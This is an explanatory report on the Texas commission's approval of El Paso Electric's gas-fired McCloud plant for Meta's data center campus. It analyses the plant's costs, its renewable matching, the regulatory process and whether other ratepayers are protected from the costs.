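Comparing the two plants by cost per kilowatt also makes McCloud look like a worse choice than it is for a customer not supplied by the grid. Newman 6 has a grid to back it up, and it was added to an existing power station, which probably saved money on site works and connections. Turbine prices may also have risen since 2023.

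An off-grid plant would need at least two turbines of that size to keep supplying a 220 MW load when one failed. At Newman 6's price, two would cost $434 million. If each were out of service 10% of the time, independently, both would be out for about 88 hours a year. A third turbine would cut that to about nine hours and raise the cost to $651 million. McCloud's $551.8 million falls between those two totals. The turbines' main cost advantage comes once a plant joins the grid and no longer has to provide all its own backup.

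### The cost per megawatt-hour

El Paso Electric told the commission that McCloud's electricity would cost an average of $41.70 per MWh, according to Cleanview. The utility gave averages of $22.54 for Newman 6 and $26.75 for its plants in far east El Paso and Sunland Park, New Mexico. Cleanview does not say what these averages include.

These figures are unlikely to be fuel costs alone. If they were, and all the plants paid the same price for gas, McCloud would have to burn 85% more gas per MWh than Newman 6. Assuming Newman 6 is about as efficient as a typical large turbine, McCloud would then be converting less than a fifth of the gas's energy into electricity, while small gas engines usually convert about a third. The McCloud figure probably includes substantial maintenance or operating fees, unless its gas is much more expensive.

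The averages probably leave out the cost of construction. If a utility recovered 10% of a plant's construction cost each year to cover depreciation, interest, taxes and profit, the annual charge for McCloud would be about $55 million, or $32 per MWh at the expected output. That would leave less than $10 of the $41.70 for gas, maintenance and ERock's fees, which seems low but is possible with very cheap West Texas gas. On the same assumption, Newman 6 would have almost nothing left for fuel if it ran at half its capacity over the year.

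The averages therefore most likely cover fuel, operation and maintenance. If so, McCloud's total cost would be about $74 per MWh, and its operating costs alone would exceed Newman 6's by about $33 million a year for the same output. ERock's chief executive, John Carrington, called the plant a "low-cost" asset for the grid. That is hard to reconcile with the utility's own figures, because the plant is expensive compared with El Paso Electric's other gas plants, though it may be cheap compared with leaving a data center idle.

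These figures also allow a rough comparison with solar. Copperhead and Black Mountain will cost about $872 million before tax credits for 300 MW of solar and 250 MW of batteries. At 30% of maximum output, the panels would average 90 MW, so matching the second block's annual use would take 2.2 times as many panels and batteries, at a cost of about $1.9 billion. McCloud would cost $551.8 million to build and, at $41.70 per MWh, about $1.4 billion to run for 20 years. The totals are close, although the solar project would still need backup and McCloud's engines might not last 20 years. Gas also has an advantage because most of its costs come later. Even with these differences, a proper study could have favored either option.

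### Matching the gas with renewable energy

Meta said in a June 2026 letter to the city council that it has matched all its annual electricity use with renewable energy since 2020, and it promised to do the same for El Paso. Annual matching means supporting projects that produce as many megawatt-hours of clean energy in a year as the data center uses. The two amounts do not have to match in any particular hour.

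A 660 MW solar farm would produce about as much electricity in a year as McCloud's expected 1.73 million MWh, so Meta could report a 100% match. The engines would still burn the same amount of gas, because an islanded plant cannot receive power from a solar farm on the grid. The solar farm would supply other customers, while all of the second block's electricity would come from gas, day and night.

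The solar farm's benefit comes from supplying those other customers. If the farm would not have been built without Meta's money, it lets grid-connected plants burn less gas during the day, but if El Paso Electric would have built it anyway, the match changes little except who pays. Hourly matching would be a stricter test because it requires clean supply in the same hours as the demand. Solar without storage would cover less than half of a steady load under that test.

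Meta intends to use a green tariff, under which a customer agrees to pay for renewable energy that the utility adds to its system. The letter links to El Paso Electric's Green Energy Rider, which the city approved in August 2023, a few months before it backed the data center. Meta says it will pay the full cost of the projects. Neither Meta nor El Paso Electric answered when Inside Climate News asked them in January 2026 how the matching would work.

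The scale will be a challenge if Meta relies on local solar. Matching a 1 GW campus with a 90% load factor would take about 3,000 MW of panels, ten times the solar in Copperhead and Black Mountain combined. On a mild spring day, the panels could generate far more than El Paso Electric's customers, including the campus, were using. The utility would have to store the surplus, export it or switch some panels off. Wind power or projects on other grids would ease the problem, and Argus Media reports that Meta plans to pay for renewable generation "elsewhere". In its letter, however, Meta promises new projects on the grids where it operates, including El Paso's.

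Meta has still not publicly named any clean energy project for El Paso. It supports more than 5 GW of clean energy in Texas but did not say that any of it would supply El Paso Electric.

On present evidence, Copperhead and Black Mountain should not count toward the match. In its application, El Paso Electric describes them as resources for its Texas customers, does not mention Meta or the green tariff, and says it will seek to recover their costs through its general rates. If Meta later claimed their output, it would have to take over those costs to keep its promise to pay in full.

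## How the state approved the gas plant

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the McCloud plant on December 3, 2026, about a year after El Paso Electric applied. The approval was conditional on Meta paying all costs associated with the plant. The City of El Paso had asked the commission to deny the application. Two administrative law judges had recommended approval only if other customers were protected from the plant's costs for its whole life. According to city officials, the judges also found that El Paso Electric had not adequately considered alternatives.

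### What a certificate permits

A regulated Texas utility needs a certificate of convenience and necessity before it builds a power plant. Companies that sell power into the competitive ERCOT market can build without one, because their investors bear the loss if a plant turns out to be a mistake. El Paso Electric has a monopoly in its service area and normally recovers the cost of its plants through customers' bills, so the state first decides whether a plant is needed.

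Under a broad legal test, the commission must find that the certificate is necessary for the service, convenience or safety of the public. It weighs how adequate the existing service is, whether customers need more, and how approval would affect the utility and its neighbors. It can also consider environmental effects and the probable effect on customers' costs. The statute does not rank these factors or limit approval to the cheapest plant. A utility must serve the customers in its certificated area, so El Paso Electric could negotiate timing and terms with Meta but could not refuse service outright.

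A certificate to build a power plant does not set electricity prices. El Paso Electric did not ask to change its rates when it applied to build its Newman 6 turbine in November 2019, according to its *Certificate of Convenience and Necessity* notice. The commission approved the turbine 11 months later at a planned cost of $163.8 million, according to the El Paso Times' *Texas Public Utility Commission OKs El Paso Electric power plant project over opposition* (2020). Newman 6 cost $217 million in the end, 32% more than planned. El Paso Electric sought to recover that money in a separate rate case, which was still open in January 2026.

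The certificate still matters for bills because, once the commission has found a plant necessary, opponents will struggle to argue in a later rate case that the utility should never have built it. The rate case is more likely to focus on whether the utility spent the money sensibly. Opponents of the plant itself have the best chance of stopping it before construction.

### Who takes part and who decides

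The commission's staff act as a party separate from the commissioners in certificate cases and file their own testimony. In El Paso Electric's previous case, for a 100 MW solar farm with a 100 MW battery, a staff witness testified in part about the utility's 2023 request for bids (Gotora, 2025, *Direct Testimony of Tsungirirai Gotora*). El Paso Electric issued no such request for McCloud.

Others can ask to intervene if the outcome could harm their interests. Cities and large industrial customers often do, and a state office represents households and small businesses. Intervenors can question witnesses, submit evidence and see documents the public cannot. "Intervention doesn't necessarily mean opposition," city representative Chris Canales told El Paso Matters, a local news organization, when the city joined the McCloud case.

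If the parties cannot settle, judges from a separate agency, the State Office of Administrative Hearings, hear the evidence and write a proposal for decision. The commission then schedules the case for a public meeting and sets deadlines for the parties' written responses. The office's *Proposal for Decision* (2025) in a case brought by another utility, Entergy Texas, went through these steps. The five commissioners can accept, change or reject a proposal, but Texas law requires them to explain in writing any change to the judges' findings.

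### The application and the city's response

El Paso Electric filed its application in December 2025. It cited "near-term system capacity constraints" and Meta's faster construction schedule, Perez reports. The utility would first pay for the plant from its own cash, equity and borrowing, then recover the cost from Meta through a special rate. It had not yet filed that rate, so the commission was considering the plant before approving how Meta would be charged for it.

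In its application, El Paso Electric also told the commission that after the bridge period it planned to add McCloud's cost to the total it uses to set its general rates, according to Cleanview. The commission would have to agree first, and utility spokesperson Jacob Reyes said there would be no cost to existing customers "unless and until" it did.

The city council voted unanimously on January 6, 2026, to intervene, and the city filed its motion the next day. Mayor Renard Johnson said this was routine and did not amount to opposition. Canales was concerned about cost after the first five years, though he did not expect the utility to charge other customers for the plant. He also opposed El Paso Electric adding a new gas plant to its permanent fleet after that period, regardless of who paid.

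Reyes said the utility was disappointed because the city had approved incentives to attract Meta and should support the investments needed to serve it. But the city could want the data center and still object to this way of powering it, especially as El Paso Electric was already seeking about $85 million more a year from customers in its rate case.

The city and the utility then tried to settle, but they had not reached an agreement by June 18, when the city announced its formal opposition. City Attorney Karla Nieman said the city had proposed protections that would hold families and businesses harmless, but that El Paso Electric "chose not to provide those assurances."

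### The city's five objections

The City of El Paso and its expert raised five main objections in their testimony. Meta said little in public about them. It did not respond to El Paso Matters in January, and its June letter to the council addressed the issue mainly by promising to pay for the new power generation its campus needs.

The city said that El Paso Electric had let Wurldwide choose the project without seeking bids. The utility cited speed and the lack of land for solar, which explains the preference for small gas engines but not why the utility could not ask several suppliers of those engines for prices. Even a short bidding round could have tested whether Enchanted Rock's offer was reasonable.

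According to the city, El Paso Electric did not estimate the plant's costs and benefits over its life, the revenue it would need to collect, or the effect on customers' rates. The utility's main answer was that Meta would pay. It also promised in writing that future requests for rate increases would include evidence that other customers were not subsidizing Meta. That evidence would show how the utility divided its costs at the time of each request, but it would not show in 2026 whether the plant would be worth having in 2035, which the utility needed to know if it intended to keep the plant.

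The city objected that McCloud would cost more than the gas turbines in El Paso Electric's own resource plan. Reyes again answered that Meta was "fully responsible for all associated costs." That answer is less convincing for the years after the bridge period, when other customers could have to pay for the expensive plant.

**Uncertain need after 2029.** The city argued that the long-term need for McCloud depends on how far the data center grows. El Paso Electric justified the plant mainly by the need for power in 2027. Meta's later commitment to 1 GW strengthens the case for the following years.

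But if Meta's four-year initial lease starts when the first capacity opens in 2028, it will end in 2032, at about the same time as a five-year bridge period starting in 2027. Meta could leave just as El Paso Electric was deciding what to do with the plant. The utility might still want the capacity to replace the older gas plants it plans to retire, but it would then have to compare McCloud with other replacements, as the city originally wanted.

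**Unproven technology.** The city said the utility had not adequately evaluated Enchanted Rock's experience or the performance of similar plants. El Paso Electric's replies in the press focused on cost and speed. While the plant is disconnected from the grid, a breakdown would cut power to part of Meta's campus without affecting the grid, so Meta bears most of this risk. Other customers would share it only if they later relied on McCloud, and by then the engines would have several years of operating records.

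Nieman also argued that El Paso Electric had not performed "the analysis Texas law and regulations require." If the judges had fully accepted this argument, they could have recommended denial outright.

### The hearing

According to Lopez (2026) in *Hearings begin on El Paso Electric's proposed power plant for Meta*, the city's opposition was a major reason for the hearing, which began on July 8. El Paso Electric maintained that the plant would cost almost $500 million and would not affect other customers. The city had put the cost at $551.8 million three weeks earlier.

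The two sides were still discussing a settlement when the two-day hearing opened, according to the City of El Paso's *City Continues Advocacy for Ratepayer Protections* (2026). Both had reasons to compromise. The utility needed a decision soon to have any chance of running the plant in 2027, and the city risked another defeat. In 2020, the commission had unanimously approved Newman 6, which the city also opposed, in less than a minute and without comment.

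The political setting had changed since then. On June 10, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to protect residential customers from the costs of data centers, and on July 24 he released their response (Lopez, 2026, *Texas utility agencies say they're taking action to protect ratepayers*). El Paso is outside ERCOT's grid, but the commission regulates El Paso Electric's Texas rates. The commissioners would have found it awkward to approve a plant for a single data center that year without addressing who would pay.

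### What the judges recommended

The judges issued their proposal on September 23, earlier than the October date the city had expected. Ramirez (2026), in *City Council authorizes ongoing negotiations to protect ratepayers*, sets out its main terms:

- The commission may approve the plant only with protections intended to prevent customers other than Meta from paying its construction and operating costs, for the life of the facility.
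- Without those protections, the commission should deny the application.
- El Paso Electric may not simply shift the costs to other customers later. It must first return to the commission and demonstrate that they should pay.

The judges recommended approving the plant, but they also accepted the city's central demand on costs. El Paso Electric had offered to charge Meta during the bridge period, and the judges wanted the protection to last for the life of the plant. Local coverage treated the recommendation as a success for the utility. *El Paso Electric's application for natural gas plant clears first hurdle* (Suarez, 2026) led with the judges' support for approval and gave the conditions further down.

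The difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the utility recovered the $551.8 million construction cost in equal parts over 20 years, Meta would have paid about $138 million after a five-year bridge period, leaving about $414 million. Under El Paso Electric's plan, the utility could ask to add that balance to general rates, while the judges' terms would keep it off other customers' bills unless the utility could justify moving it.

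Both versions let El Paso Electric return to the commission, and they differ mainly in what it would have to prove. In an ordinary rate case, a utility must show that its costs are reasonable and that the plant serves its customers. Under the judges' terms, El Paso Electric would also have to show why customers should take over costs that had been Meta's responsibility, but future commissioners would still make the final decision.

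Commission staff normally make their own recommendation in such a case, but the city's announcements and the reports by Suarez and Ramirez give only the city's and the utility's positions on McCloud. It is therefore unclear whether the judges' terms were a compromise between those two or followed a proposal from the staff or another party.

### Approval despite the weak study of alternatives

City officials said the judges also found that El Paso Electric had not adequately considered alternatives or shown that McCloud was the most cost-effective option. The city opposed the application, but its account is consistent with Pskowski's report the next day that the utility had considered only gas.

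The legal test partly explains the recommendation to approve the plant despite that finding. The commission can weigh a poor study of alternatives against other factors, such as a customer's urgent need for power, so the finding counted against the application but did not require the commission to reject it.

The protections also mean that Meta would bear most of the loss from an overpriced plant, if it pays for McCloud throughout the plant's life. If the conditions worked, denial would have delayed the campus while giving other customers little extra financial protection. Without the conditions, those customers could have had to pay for a plant that nobody had shown to be a good choice, which would explain why the judges preferred denial in that case.

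The weakness of this reasoning is that a study in 2026 could have compared the options before most of the money was spent. By 2032 the engines will already exist, and using them may look cheaper than building something new, even if another option would have been better at the start. The judges' terms let the commission reject the cost later, but they cannot restore the choices available before construction.

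Canales' objection to adding gas to the utility's permanent fleet would apply even if Meta paid the full cost, so a condition on cost cannot address every consequence of the choice.

### The city's counteroffer

On September 28, five days after the recommendation, the city council authorized its attorney to keep negotiating and ask for a "full hold harmless." The city wanted protection from the plant's construction and operating costs and from other financial effects, including the possible loss of credits from off-system sales.

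Off-system sales are sales of spare electricity to other utilities. If El Paso Electric sold 50 MW for 1,000 hours at a profit of $20 per MWh, it would earn $1 million, and any share it credited to customers would lower their bills. The most likely threat to those credits is that serving Meta would leave the utility with less power to sell. This loss would not appear in McCloud's accounts, so a rule limited to the plant's own costs would not cover it.

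This demand went beyond the judges' recommendations. The city had already won much of what it wanted, but the demand also gave it a reason to keep negotiating, because the commission could still weaken the protections.

### The commission's decision

The commission had to issue a final order by December 7, 2026. That date is consistent with a 366-day limit in Texas law for decisions on newly built power plants. The commissioners voted four days before the deadline.

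The commission authorized the plant and required Meta to pay all of its costs, Walton reports. The city failed to stop the plant. El Paso Electric may still connect it to the grid later, and the commission did not rule out making it a permanent part of the utility's system.

The four versions of the protection compare as follows:

| Version | Protection for other customers |
|---|---|
| El Paso Electric's application | Meta pays all costs during the bridge period; the utility then plans to seek recovery through general rates |
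| Judges' recommendation | Other customers do not pay construction or operating costs for the life of the plant, unless the utility later shows that they should |
| City's counteroffer | Other customers are also protected from indirect losses, such as smaller credits from power sales |
| Commission's condition | Meta pays all costs associated with the plant |

On a plain reading, "all costs" is broader than the application, because it has no five-year limit, and it seems at least as broad as the judges' "construction and operating costs." But the phrase does not make clear whether the utility can later ask other customers to pay, as the judges would have allowed, or whether indirect losses are included. A smaller credit from power sales would cost customers money, but El Paso Electric could say that this is not a cost of the plant.

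For the same reason, the reported condition does not show whether the commission adopted the judges' terms unchanged. If the commission altered their findings, it should explain why in its written order. The order's terms for any costs still unpaid when the bridge period ends or Meta leaves will matter most to customers.

The condition must also be applied through El Paso Electric, which holds the certificate. The commission regulates what the utility charges, so the practical way to make Meta pay is through Meta's rate and its contract with the utility. If Meta stopped paying, a strict condition would leave El Paso Electric's owners with the loss. The next important document is the special rate for McCloud, which should show which costs Meta pays and what it owes if it leaves early.

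### The appeal to lawmakers

The commissioners also called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue, according to Walton. The Texas Legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

One reason to involve lawmakers is that the McCloud order covers only one plant. If another utility proposed a similar plant for another data center, its customers would have to argue for the same protection in a new case. A law could make the large customer responsible from the start and require it to provide security for the full cost.

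A law would also be harder to undo than a condition in an order. The commissioners who approved McCloud may not be the ones who decide on its costs in the 2030s, and their successors could disagree about what is fair. Lawmakers could limit that discretion, for example by barring a utility from moving such a plant into general rates unless it first compared the plant with competing bids.

Texas passed a law on large electricity users in 2025, Senate Bill 6, but its main rules for connecting them apply to the ERCOT grid, which does not include El Paso. A new law limited to the same grid would do little for El Paso Electric's customers.

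Until lawmakers act, those customers depend on the commission's order. The city can ask the commission to reconsider the order, then appeal in state court. An appeal would make the most sense if the written order lets El Paso Electric shift McCloud's costs more easily than the judges recommended.

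## Whether other electricity customers are protected from the cost

El Paso Electric's other customers are fairly well protected from the cost of the McCloud plant and of equipment built only for Meta. They are less protected from costs they share with Meta, such as fuel, new power lines and plants built for general growth. Meta says it has also given the utility a guarantee against stranded cost, which is money spent on equipment that its intended customer no longer uses or pays for. Meta has not disclosed the size of the guarantee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would cover the loss if the company left.

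### How a power plant's cost reaches a bill

A regulated utility pays for a power plant first and collects the money from customers over decades. In a rate case, the commission decides how much the utility may collect each year. That amount covers running costs, taxes, depreciation (a yearly share of the plant's cost) and a return for the lenders and shareholders who financed the plant.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a plant that will last 40 years, borrowing half at 5% and raising half from shareholders. If the commission allows shareholders a 9.4% return, customers would pay $2.5 million for interest, $4.7 million for profit, $2.5 million for depreciation and about $1.2 million for income tax in the first year. The total is about $10.9 million, or 11% of the plant's cost, not including fuel or maintenance. The annual charge shrinks as the utility recovers its investment.

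The commission then divides the total among groups of customers, largely according to how much power each group uses and when. Between rate cases, a utility can add some costs to bills through riders, which are separate charges for items such as new lines. Fuel has its own charge, which the utility adjusts to match its actual spending. In July 2026, for example, El Paso Electric asked to return $47.2 million it had over-collected for fuel, according to its *Notice of Application to Implement an Interim Fuel Refund* (2026).

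### Meta's special rate

Meta could have taken service under El Paso Electric's ordinary rate for large customers. The utility instead designed a rate for data centers, arguing that such a large and steady load costs a different amount to serve. Before the rate took effect in August 2025, Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman raised the concern that other customers could subsidize Meta, Mendoza-Moyers reports.

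The rate came out of a settlement, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas described in its June 2025 proposed order. The city, the commission's staff, the steelmaker Vinton Steel and a group of large industrial customers signed the settlement. The industrial customers had reason to press for protections because they would share the cost of any subsidy to Meta.

El Paso Electric's *Schedule No. 33A Large Economic Development Service Rate* (2025) sets these main charges:

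| Charge | June to September | October to May |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, per kilowatt per month | $13.42 | $10.53 |
| Energy, weekdays from noon to 6 p.m. | 15.102 cents per kWh | No separate peak price |
| Energy, all other hours | 0.264 cents per kWh | 0.264 cents per kWh |

The demand charge mainly covers the cost of keeping enough power plants and lines ready, so it depends on the highest half hour of use in the month. Meta pays for fuel separately, through the same kind of adjustable charge as other customers.

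The rate also sets a minimum demand charge. Each month, Meta pays for its actual peak, 50 MW, or 80% of its highest summer peak of the past year, whichever is greatest. El Paso Electric had proposed 75%, and the settlement raised it to 80%.

Several other terms protect customers:

- El Paso Electric must keep costs incurred specifically for Meta out of the riders for new lines and power plants.
- The utility must review the added cost of serving Meta every year and share the results with the parties, although it can keep them confidential.
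- In the first rate case after service begins, it must provide evidence that other customers are not subsidizing Meta.

Service under the rate is limited to five years unless El Paso Electric extends it and regulators agree. The parties did not settle how to divide costs after that. The utility promised to propose a permanent rate for large, steady loads with financial protections for other customers, but the parties could still oppose its terms.

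One weakness is that El Paso Electric based the rate on costs from its 2021 rate case, before it had finished the Newman 6 turbine. The settlement required the utility to request an update within 90 days of the final order in its next rate case. By July 2026, the commission was considering changes to the rate, and the city council had voted to take part in the case, according to the City of El Paso's *City Council Authorizes Intervention in EP Electric EDR* (2026).

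The update matters more because Meta's plans have grown. The schedule has a 50 MW minimum but no maximum, so under it a 1 GW campus could pay prices that El Paso Electric calculated for a much smaller one.

### Testing the $40 million claim

Meta told the city council in June 2026 that its payments would cover about $40 million a year in existing electricity costs that current customers would otherwise bear. That amount would average about $87 a year for each of El Paso Electric's 460,000 customers.

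The reasoning behind the claim is sound. Many of a utility's costs, such as the debt on its existing plants, stay the same when a new customer arrives. If the new customer pays part of these costs, the other customers can pay less.

The published rate gives a way to check the amount. A 220 MW load with a 90% load factor would pay roughly:

- $30.3 million in demand charges
- $15.6 million for energy on summer weekday afternoons
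- $4.3 million for energy at all other times

The total is about $50 million a year, before fuel, riders and taxes. It could relieve other customers of $40 million a year only if serving Meta added no more than about $10 million a year in costs other than fuel.

The $10 million figure is low. If each dollar of new equipment costs customers 10 cents a year, $10 million a year would cover only $100 million of equipment, or about $455 per kilowatt of Meta's load. Newman 6 cost $952 per kilowatt. If El Paso Electric eventually had to add 220 MW of capacity at that price because of Meta, the annual cost would be about $21 million, and the benefit to other customers would drop to about $29 million. New lines and substations would reduce that benefit further.

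Meta's $40 million figure is therefore a believable estimate of its contribution to existing costs, but the net saving for other customers is probably smaller. Meta did not show its calculation. It may have used a higher, updated rate or a load above 220 MW, either of which would raise its payments.

Meta's payments could also be lower than $50 million, because the rate has an option for customers that buy renewable power through a program called Green Energy Plus. El Paso Electric would subtract the renewable output from the customer's use every 15 minutes and charge only $7.80 per kilowatt in summer and $6.12 in other months. If Meta chose this option and relied on solar power, its demand would still reach 220 MW at night, but its demand charges would fall to about $17.6 million. The discount is fair only to the extent that the solar farms reduce the number of other plants the utility needs.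 It is unclear whether Meta will use this option, because its letter cited a different green tariff.

Customers may also have to wait for any benefit. El Paso Electric's base rates stay fixed between rate cases, so at first the utility keeps most of the extra revenue from Meta. It filed its last two rate cases in 2021 and 2025, and the second took 13 months. If it files the next one in 2029, Meta's payments might not lower other customers' base rates until 2030.

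### The McCloud plant after the bridge period

The risk to other customers from McCloud comes after the bridge period, when El Paso Electric may ask to move the plant's remaining cost into general rates. It is unclear whether the December order would allow that.

El Paso Electric has a financial reason to ask. If shareholders financed half of the $551.8 million plant and earned the 9.4% return the commission allowed in 2026, they would make about $26 million in profit in the first year. The utility would lose that income if Meta stopped paying and no other customer took over the payments.

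Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Argus Media that he knew of little precedent for a temporary arrangement of this kind. He added that once a plant joins a utility's general system, regulators must still divide its operating costs, maintenance and depreciation among customers, even if one customer paid to build it.

If customers paid an illustrative annual charge of 10% on the plant's full $551.8 million cost, they would owe about $55 million a year. Spread evenly over 460,000 customers, that would be about $120 each per year, or $10 a month.

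This is not a forecast, and the real figure would probably be lower for a typical home:

- **The remaining cost would be smaller.** If $414 million were left after the bridge period, the annual charge would fall to about $41 million.
- **Meta would pay a share.** A 1 GW campus would account for roughly 32% of a combined peak of 3,173 MW, using the utility's 2020 record for everyone else. If the commission divided the cost by peak demand, other customers would owe about $28 million, or $62 each.
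- **Homes use less than the average customer.** The 460,000 customers include factories, military sites and large businesses, which would pay much more than a household.

The cost could be higher because the illustration leaves out fuel and maintenance, and the commission might assign most of the plant's cost to Texas customers instead of sharing it with New Mexico. The cost per customer also depends on the customer count. Mayor Renard Johnson has referred to nearly 700,000 customers, according to the City of El Paso's *City Urges State to Extend Data Center Ratepayer Protections to El Paso* (2026), though he may have been counting residents instead of accounts. Dividing the original $55 million by 700,000 gives about $79 each.

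As long as the December condition holds, other customers should pay nothing for McCloud. The illustration shows what they could lose if a future commission lifted the condition.

### The first 220 MW

Meta's first 220 MW will come from El Paso Electric's existing system, so the McCloud order does little to protect other customers from the effects of that demand. Meta could use up older, cheaper capacity, and the utility would then have to build more expensive plants for everyone else.

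Suppose existing customers need 2,000 MW of capacity that costs $100 per kilowatt a year, and Meta's 220 MW requires new capacity at $150. The total cost is $233 million a year. If every customer pays the same average price, that price rises from $100 to about $105 per kilowatt. Meta then pays about $23 million a year for capacity that costs $33 million, and the other customers pay the remaining $10 million or so through higher rates.

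In this example, the other customers subsidize Meta even though it gets no discount. El Paso Electric told the commission that Meta's rate was not a discount and reflected the full cost of service. If the utility measured that cost by averages, other customers could still be subsidizing Meta in this way.

The annual review is a better protection because it covers the added cost of serving Meta. The settlement also requires the special rate to be no lower than that cost. But El Paso Electric estimates that cost, and the estimate depends on which new plants it attributes to Meta.

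El Paso Electric says it needs the Copperhead and Black Mountain solar and battery projects to meet growth in demand from its Texas customers, who include Meta. At a 10% annual charge, the projects' $872 million cost would be about $87 million a year before tax credits. If the utility attributes all of that cost to general growth, the rule against passing Meta's own costs on to other customers will not apply, even if Meta's arrival made the projects necessary sooner.

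The fairest test would compare the costs of two plans for the whole system, one with Meta and one without. If the plan with Meta cost $60 million a year more, other customers would gain $10 million a year if Meta paid $70 million, but lose $10 million if it paid $50 million. El Paso Electric could include this comparison in the evidence it has promised for its next rate case.

### Fuel and surplus power

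During the bridge period, McCloud's gas should not affect other customers' fuel charges, because Meta must pay all of the plant's costs. But for the first 220 MW, Meta and other customers will draw on the same group of plants, and Meta's steady use will require El Paso Electric to run them more.

The cheapest plants run first, so the extra power comes from more expensive plants or from purchases. This raises the average cost of fuel, which all customers would pay, including Meta.

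The typical home uses 684 kWh a month, according to El Paso Electric (2026), so each $1 increase in the average fuel cost per megawatt-hour would add about $8 a year to its bill. The special rate does not clearly prevent this, unless the annual review counts the cost of the extra fuel and the commission raises Meta's charges to match. Adding cheap solar power could offset some of the increase during the day, but not at night.

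Serving Meta could also reduce the credits customers receive from El Paso Electric's sales of surplus power. If a quarter of the electricity used by Meta's first 220 MW would otherwise have been sold at a profit of $20 per MWh, the lost profit would be about $8.7 million a year. If all of that profit would have gone to customers, they would lose an average of $19 each a year.

Ramirez reports that the city wanted its "full hold harmless" to include this loss, but the December condition may not cover it. While McCloud is disconnected from the grid, it does not affect the utility's surplus. The loss would come from the first 220 MW, so Meta's special rate is the better place to address it.

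Once McCloud joins the grid, it could generate more power to sell. The commission would then have to decide whether the profit should go to Meta, which paid for the plant, or to all customers.

### New lines

The special rate keeps the cost of lines and substations built only for Meta out of the riders that other customers pay. That rule clearly covers a substation beside the campus.

A line that serves Meta but also strengthens the wider grid is harder to classify. Suppose such a line costs $300 million, with an annual charge of $30 million. If the commission treats it as Meta's line, Meta pays the full $30 million. If it splits the charge in proportion to peak demand, a 1 GW campus pays about $9.5 million a year and other customers pay the remaining $20.5 million, or about $45 each per year.

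Meta says the new infrastructure will make the grid more resilient for all customers. That may be true, but El Paso Electric would use the same argument to spread the cost among all customers. It would be fairer to charge other customers only for improvements they would have needed without Meta, and only when they would have needed them.

The settlement allows the parties to challenge how costs are divided. When El Paso Electric seeks to recover the cost of new lines or plants, the commission must consider in its review whether the utility incurred any of that cost because of Meta. The city can object during that review, but it will need detailed engineering evidence to succeed.

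### If Meta leaves or uses less

The special rate's minimum payment protects other customers in the short term. If Meta reached 220 MW in September and then shut down, it would still owe demand charges on 176 MW, or 80% of that peak. Over the next 11 months it would pay about $22 million.

After that, other customers lose most of this protection. The minimum drops to 50 MW, and a customer that stays below 50 MW for a year moves to a different rate for smaller data centers. Payments under a minimum that lasts less than a year cannot cover the cost of lines and plants that El Paso Electric expects to use for decades.

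A slow start could also be expensive, because the 80% rule applies only to demand that Meta has already reached. If El Paso Electric prepared to serve 220 MW but the campus peaked at 60 MW in its first year, Meta would pay about $8 million in demand charges instead of $30 million. Unless Meta's contract set a higher minimum, other customers or the utility's owners would have to cover the difference.

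Meta's separate guarantee is supposed to deal with these longer-term risks. In its June letter, Meta described an agreement with El Paso Electric that provides "financial assurances/backstop to ensure that no stranded costs exist." To test that promise, a reader would need to compare the guarantee with this amount:

**Possible loss = cost not yet recovered − value of the equipment to other customers − payments Meta owes when it leaves**

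In 2032, $414 million of the McCloud plant's cost would still be unrecovered. If Meta left then and owed $100 million on leaving, and the plant were worth $250 million to the rest of the system, the possible loss would be $64 million. The guarantee would have to cover at least that much.

The equipment's value is the hardest part to estimate. El Paso Electric might need McCloud to replace older gas plants, but the engines may be heavily worn by then and other sources could be cheaper. Lines and substations may also have little value without a large customer nearby.

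The guarantee's form and duration matter as much as its size. Cash or a bank's letter of credit would be available even if Meta disputed the bill, while enforcing an ordinary promise to pay might take years in court. The guarantee also needs to last until the cost has been recovered. Meta's special rate, the bridge period and its initial lease could all end in 2032 or 2033, when much of the equipment will still be fairly new.

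### Who stands behind the contracts

Meta's subsidiary Wurldwide LLC is the customer named in the special rate case. A parent company is not normally responsible for a subsidiary's debts unless it has agreed to be, so other customers are best protected if Meta has guaranteed Wurldwide's payments.

This matters more now that BlackRock's funds own most of the campus and Meta is a tenant. The change of ownership does not by itself weaken the contracts, because a tenant can still be the utility's customer and pay the full bill. But if Meta ended its lease, the owners would have empty buildings, and El Paso Electric would need to know which company owed the remaining costs.

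Meta described the stranded-cost guarantee seven weeks before it announced the venture. Meta said the agreement was between "Meta and EPE" but did not say whether the parent company had signed it. If the parent signed, the guarantee should survive the sale of the buildings. If only Wurldwide signed, the guarantee's value depends on what Wurldwide still owns and whether another company has backed the guarantee.

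Meta has published the size and length of its guarantee to the venture's investors, but not those of its guarantee to El Paso Electric.

Under a strict reading of the December condition, El Paso Electric's owners would bear the loss if Meta stopped paying for McCloud. That would protect customers' bills at first, but a large enough loss could later raise the utility's costs and make it harder for the company to borrow.

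### The 2026 rate increase

El Paso Electric's general rate increase in 2026 was mostly unrelated to Meta. The utility requested it in January 2025, nine months before Meta broke ground, to recover money it had already invested. It asked for another $93 million a year from Texas customers, which would have added about $22.39 a month to a typical household bill, according to the City of El Paso.

The Newman 6 turbine was a major cause. El Paso Electric says in its *Rate Case FAQs* that the turbine will replace three inefficient, 60-year-old units. The utility wanted Texas customers to pay the full $217 million cost, but the commission decided that New Mexico customers should share it.

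The commission acted on the request on February 20, 2026, setting the allowed return on equity at 9.4% instead of the 10.7% El Paso Electric wanted. The City of El Paso estimated that the typical household would pay about $13.71 more a month, but the commission's staff still had to calculate the total amount. The City's estimate comes to about $165 a year, compared with $120 in the McCloud illustration.

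Other bill changes also have separate causes. In June 2026, El Paso Electric asked for another $14.4 million to pay for capacity from existing solar and battery projects, which would add $1.72 a month to a typical Texas household bill. Its notice does not mention Meta. The utility has also requested $70.5 million more a year from its New Mexico customers, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *EPE Rate Proposal Case*.

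Not every increase since the project began can therefore be attributed to Meta. The next Texas rate case will be harder to interpret, because it could include lines and plants that serve both Meta and general growth. A change in bills alone would not show whether customers were subsidizing Meta.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and state rules

The White House has backed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which big technology companies would cover the cost of supplying their data centers instead of leaving it to other customers. Argus Media reports that the McCloud arrangement fits the pledge during the bridge period but leaves many of the later costs for regulators to decide.

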